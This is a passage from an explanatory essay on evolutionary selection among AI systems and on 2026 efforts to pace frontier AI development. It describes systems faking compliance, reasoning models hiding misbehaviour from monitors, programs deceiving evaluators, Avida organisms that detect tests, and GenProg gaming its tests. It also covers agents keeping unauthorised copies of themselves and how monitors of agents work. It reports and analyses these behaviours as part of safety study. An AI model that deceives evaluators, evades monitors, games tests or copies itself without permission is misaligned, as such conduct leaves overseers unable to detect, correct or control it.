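Real compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty makes self-direction worth the risk, while a stronger one hurts compliant systems so much when evaluators misjudge them that systems that only appear to comply do better.

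This supports accurate evaluation more than mild penalties. If evaluators were wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, compliance would do best even if they allowed self-directed systems no copies. Raising the disadvantage of faking compliance from 15% to 20% would also remove the upper limit on the penalty. But if the disadvantage of faking were smaller than the 10% disadvantage of real compliance, no penalty would make compliance the best option.

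Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers penalised reasoning models during training for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up, which made their reasoning less useful as a warning.

### After the controls end

Suppose the penalties work, but people later lose or abandon control over copying and then restore systems regardless of behaviour. In every normal generation, an aligned type then falls behind a self-directed type by however much alignment reduces its copying. If it leaves 5% fewer copies per generation, and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its initial value in one human generation.

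The decline is much slower if people keep favouring aligned systems when choosing which to restore. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, again with 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share was still at least 87% one human generation after the controls ended. In the long run it fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. Anyone who checked after a few decades would conclude that lifting the controls had been safe. Selection cannot bring back a self-directed type that people have completely eliminated, although a new training run could.

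People can keep control only if they can manage without the systems they may need to switch off. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another form of insurance. If serious AI failures occur in 3% of human generations, and independence reduces a person's reproductive success by 30%, selection favours a population in which only 3/30, or 10%, stay independent. Human evolution is far too slow to matter here, but a hospital faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to keep staff who can work without AI, because their salaries become harder to justify as its AI becomes more reliable.

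### AI systems that design their successors

Instances in Lo and Zhao's model inherit a fixed tendency to help people. If AI systems design their own successors, people will have to choose between designs that they did not make and may not fully understand. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, and people control only its fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give it to produce more programs.

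Fitness doesn't have to rise under these conditions. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, people will have only worse and worse programs to choose from. A program's own fitness is also a poor predictor of how well its line will do. Suppose one line has a fitness of 2 in every generation, while another starts at 1.5 and then produces successors with a fitness of 2.5. Over three generations, the second line's fitness multiplies to 1.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 9.4, compared with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for the first. A developer who kept only the fitter of the two original programs would have discarded the line that was more successful by the third generation.

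Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. It preserves what earlier programs achieved, much as a developer might keep an old version running in case its replacement turns out worse.

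This guarantee is only as reliable as the measure of fitness. Harris considers programs that gain computing power partly through real ability and partly by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two contributions add together and evolve independently, selection maximises both. For example, if a program can gain up to 10 units of computing power through ability and up to 3 through deception, the population will approach 13 units per program.

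The proof assumes that deception is advantageous. If a successful deception gains 3 units and a detected one loses 10, deception is advantageous only if people detect it less than 3/13 of the time, about 23%. If they detect it more often, honest programs have higher fitness, and the same theorem predicts that they will take over. Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about how often deception is advantageous, which the theorem can't settle.

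Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that programs gain nothing by fooling a human judge. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the test. Such tests would also be hard to write for some of the qualities people most want, such as candour about mistakes. Even if programs do well on average, one disastrous program could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

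Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives a numerical example in which a population of agents passes a safety check and later fails it, although no individual agent changes. Nine agents have a 1% rate of unauthorised copying and one has a 51% rate, so the average is 6%. After two generations the average rises to 16%, but only because Cadotte assumes that the riskier agent multiplies twice as fast as the others. The example is therefore an illustration and not evidence about real systems.

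### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

People in Harris's model never revise their test in response to what the programs do, but in a real experiment with the evolution program Avida, the experimenter did so twice. Avida runs small self-copying programs called digital organisms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria wanted to study how these organisms cope with harmful mutations, which required stopping them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

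Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying when they received them, then copy quickly once back among the others.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. Copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Repeating the test ten times would have caught all but about one in a thousand of these. But an organism that performed the tasks 1% of the time would still have passed all ten tests in about 90% of cases, though it would have gained much less. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any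 organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his tests without knowing they were being tested. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply that only an already selfish system would want to hide its selfishness, because the ability to pass tests can evolve without any wish to deceive. But the organisms copied themselves and competed to do so, and Ofria only removed some of them, so his experiment was closer to an ecosystem with an imperfect filter than to domestication.

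The same collection includes cases in which people did set the criteria for copying. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving new versions of it and keeping those that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and all the competing programs got perfect scores. Under a limit on processor use, some programs stayed idle indefinitely.

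### How well people correct their mistakes

The selectors in these stories usually noticed the problem and fixed it. Lehman and colleagues report that better tests, or bans on certain behaviours, eventually led GenProg to repair programs properly. This supports the view that breeders can recover from a badly chosen criterion. Others gave up. A group of physicists looking for new arrangements of carbon atoms got one in which all the atoms occupied the same point. They corrected their model, got another physically impossible result and ended the collaboration.

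The collection can't show how often people succeed. Its editors chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it probably exaggerates how often selection goes wrong. But it also leaves out any tricks that nobody noticed.

Customers and developers of AI systems have strong reasons to correct such mistakes too. A company whose coding agent deletes its files will look for another supplier, which gives the developer a reason to make the agent more reliable. Boudry and Friederich give the examples of airlines and nuclear power, which became safer under regulation and this kind of pressure. A few models in Palisade's tests allowed every shutdown unless told not to, which is some evidence that AI developers can produce the behaviour they want. It is weaker evidence about what the market rewards, because customers may have chosen those models for other reasons.

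In Lo and Zhao's terms, how accurately customers reward good behaviour will depend on the fault. Accuracy may be close to 100% for an agent that deletes files, because the customer soon finds out. If an agent does its work well but also keeps an unauthorised copy of itself on another server, the customer sees nothing wrong and is as likely to reward it as an honest agent. Accuracy is then 50%, at which no reward, however large, gives honest agents an advantage.

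## Whether people can slow or redirect AI development

Breeders who select by the wrong test need time to notice the mistake and correct it. Ofria could pause Avida for as long as he liked, but a company that pauses to repair its AI may lose customers to one that carries on. All four views depend on how much time people can take. Designers need time to remove a system's reasons for resisting correction, and regulators need time to find copies that spread unnoticed. If competition keeps anyone from slowing down, people may still choose between AI systems but have little say in how fast or in what direction the technology develops.

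### Three attempts at restraint

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The committee feared, for example, that bacteria with new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments.

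Only a few laboratories could do this work, and most of them depended on public grants, so funding bodies could enforce the rules. The moratorium delayed research by about seven months. Breaches were harder for outsiders to detect. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory working on the insulin gene used a carrier for the gene before the authorities had certified it, and the public learned of this only months later, from a journalist.

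Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Dozens of countries banned it after researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. People give up little by doing without it, because hardly anyone needs a cloned child and the method was unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts). Doctors and their regulators can refuse to take part. A genetic test would reveal a breach, but only if the family agreed to it. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never let independent experts test the child.

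The American government had much less success controlling strong encryption, which it treated as a weapon and barred from export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators dropped their case against him in 1996, and the government lifted most of the controls in 2000. The controls had stopped companies from selling strong encryption abroad, at some cost to those companies, but the government couldn't prevent or even detect people copying the software.

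Training the largest AI models is more like the work Berg's committee wanted to stop, since only a few companies can do it and their data centres are hard to hide. But stopping would mean giving up far more than seven months of laboratory work. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and investors expect a return on that money. Once a developer has published a model's weights, controlling their spread is more like controlling the spread of PGP. People therefore have the best chance of slowing AI before training is complete.

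### Whether the future is already written

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that people have little choice about how AI develops. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) says that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic forces, and compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship with a captain. On this view, nature largely sets the order in which people discover technologies, and if one company chose to build tools that assist workers, others would still build agents that replace those workers. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies that people can deliberately develop some technologies before others.

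Mechanize's argument is strongest on whether a useful technology will eventually exist, and encryption is a good example. The argument is weaker on when the technology arrives and what form it takes. Engineers needed the transistor before they could build a microprocessor, but that didn't determine when either was invented or how people would use them. For loss of control, the date may matter most. If researchers need two more years to learn how to make a powerful system accept correction, a two-year delay would make that system much less dangerous.

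In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that technological restraint is more common than people think. He finds that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases. He suspects that historians undercount them because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little to study.

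Many of his cases still need examination, and some may not involve restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, perhaps for cultural reasons, but poor batteries would explain it just as well. A case counts against Mechanize only if people could have built something profitable or militarily useful and chose not to. Human cloning meets this standard only weakly because it offered little profit.

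Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks people give up on restraint too early. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that those who fear a machine would seize control of the world should at least consider not building it. She observes that safety researchers enthusiastically take on enormous technical problems but treat enormous coordination problems as a reason not to try. A common reply is that a slowdown could make later progress more abrupt, because chips and ideas would pile up and developers could then use them all at once.

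Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, also rejects the comparison with an ordinary arms race, because the winner may be the AI itself. Suppose, for example, that two companies are racing to build a far more powerful AI. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both slow down, each gets 50. If either one races, there is some chance that everybody loses control, in which case each company loses 100.

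If that chance is 10%, a company that races against a slower rival can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so it has a reason to race. If the chance is 40%, it can expect only 20 and does better to slow down with its rival. But if the rival races anyway, racing too yields −10 on average and slowing down yields −40. At 40%, each company would therefore slow down if it were confident that the other would too. The airlines in the earlier example were in a worse position, because each gained by giving up control whatever its rival did. Companies that fear a disaster enough may need only a reliable way of checking on one another in order to slow down. Companies that think a disaster unlikely will race unless a law stops them.

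### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June the company called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or stop together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. The theory of competition predicts both the refusal to pause alone and the call for a joint slowdown.

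The companies did stop some work over the following months, mostly after their agents broke into other people's systems. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, at what it called a competitive cost. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

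Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction.

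On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

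Amodei thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how alignment can fail, so he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
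2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The chief executives meant different things by pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace development safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

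By the end of September, Trump and six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The United States and China had also agreed to hold further talks and set up a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline can limit the damage from an accident or misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

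### What has changed since October

Anthropic went further on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, although Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continued and will make up part of the lost time.

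This delay is better evidence that people can choose to slow down than the earlier pauses, because no accident forced it. It also seems at odds with Anthropic's February policy, which suggested that a company in a close race would keep going. But the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, although the company also joined a major share index that day. A six-week delay is also too short to show what the company would do if a rival were pulling ahead.

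In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limits recursive self-improvement and paces the most capable models. The law would let regulators ban a model they found too dangerous.

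Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing instead to limit how far a superintelligent system may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving up a level. They suggest using how well a model predicts the next piece of text as a rough measure of its intelligence, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this in different ways. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

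A private agreement between the leading companies to slow down could also be illegal, because a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law would remove this difficulty, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accuse Anthropic of using frightening stories to get rules that favour it over its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this unconvincing, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view. Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, the rules could still slow AI down.

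### How much a waiting period slows things down

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that improves the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require an initial 60 to 90 days. He compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to someone driving towards a precipice in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when they ought to stop. If reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of models, as he supposes for illustration, the rule would delay that moment by at most 84 days (6 × 14), and probably by less, since researchers can keep using the previous model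 while they wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Häggström is right about the near future, but the rule would matter more if development became much faster. If each generation takes four months to build, a two-week wait makes the cycle about 12% longer. If AI cut the time to two weeks, the same wait would double it. When each new model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. A two-week wait would therefore limit runaway improvement but barely slow progress at its present speed. The rule would also need to cover the whole system, because agents can improve without a new model by rewriting their instructions and memories.

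Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay it responds to but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

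Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly researchers can solve alignment. If a year or two is enough, a country with a lead that long could slow down to do the work without any agreement with its rivals. If it takes ten years, a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead long before the work was finished. Neither essay offers a way to measure how close researchers are to a solution, which a company would need in order to decide when to resume training.

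### Who directs research that AI helps to do

A slowdown also depends on people continuing to direct the research. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company examined internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI:

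| Level | What the AI does | Anthropic's work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task, including deciding what needs doing | None |

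"Leads" is a misleading word, because a person requests and supervises the experiment even when a model at this level runs all of it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work.

The figures on supervision may be better evidence of who is in charge. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passed about 50 to staff.

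A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic could find out which by planting known violations and counting how many reach a person. Without such a test, the figures measure how much people have delegated but not whether they would notice a problem.

#### How much AI speeds up the work

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in its public August report that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, so a pause on releases would not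 by itself slow this improvement.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If progress has doubled, this implies that it would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work.

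Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls described a much larger effect, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and that METR considered this very weak evidence. The two results can be partly reconciled. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 55 days' worth of the work 12 times as fast but cannot help with the rest. The project then takes about 50 days, so the overall speedup is only about twofold.

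The remaining 45 days would include the time people spend on checks they still do themselves. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review took 20 of those days, dropping it would shorten the project from 50 days to 30. As AI speeds up everything else, human control causes a larger share of the delay, and the temptation to give it up grows.

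Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding.

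#### Who decides when a limit has been reached

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for others to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement when the evidence matters most.

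The private version of Anthropic's August report was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

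A company that must slow down at a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it is just below it. When reasonable methods give estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, the company can reach that conclusion with little or no dishonesty. Outside evaluators reduce this problem only if they can publish their own estimate, as METR did here.

### Signs that steering is working or failing

Some of the promises of 2026 will soon face tests that could go either way:

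| What to watch | Steering is working if | Steering is failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Evaluators confirm that the safeguards are ready before it starts, even if this takes until well after January | It starts because a rival has released a better model |
| The 14-day wait | The company lengthens it as AI does more of the research | Exceptions multiply, or teams relabel capability work as safety work |
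| Regulation | An authority stops a leading company from releasing a profitable model | The voluntary accord remains the only national rule |
| Human review | Reviewers catch planted faults and halt projects | They approve nearly everything |
| The US-China hotline | One country reports an incident before the other discovers it | Neither uses it after a serious incident |

A fall in the measured rate of progress would be harder to interpret. METR's interval is so wide that a drop from 1.9 to 1.5 could be measurement error. Progress could also slow because a company ran short of chips or money. A slowdown would count as steering only if it resulted from a choice by a company that had the means to go faster.
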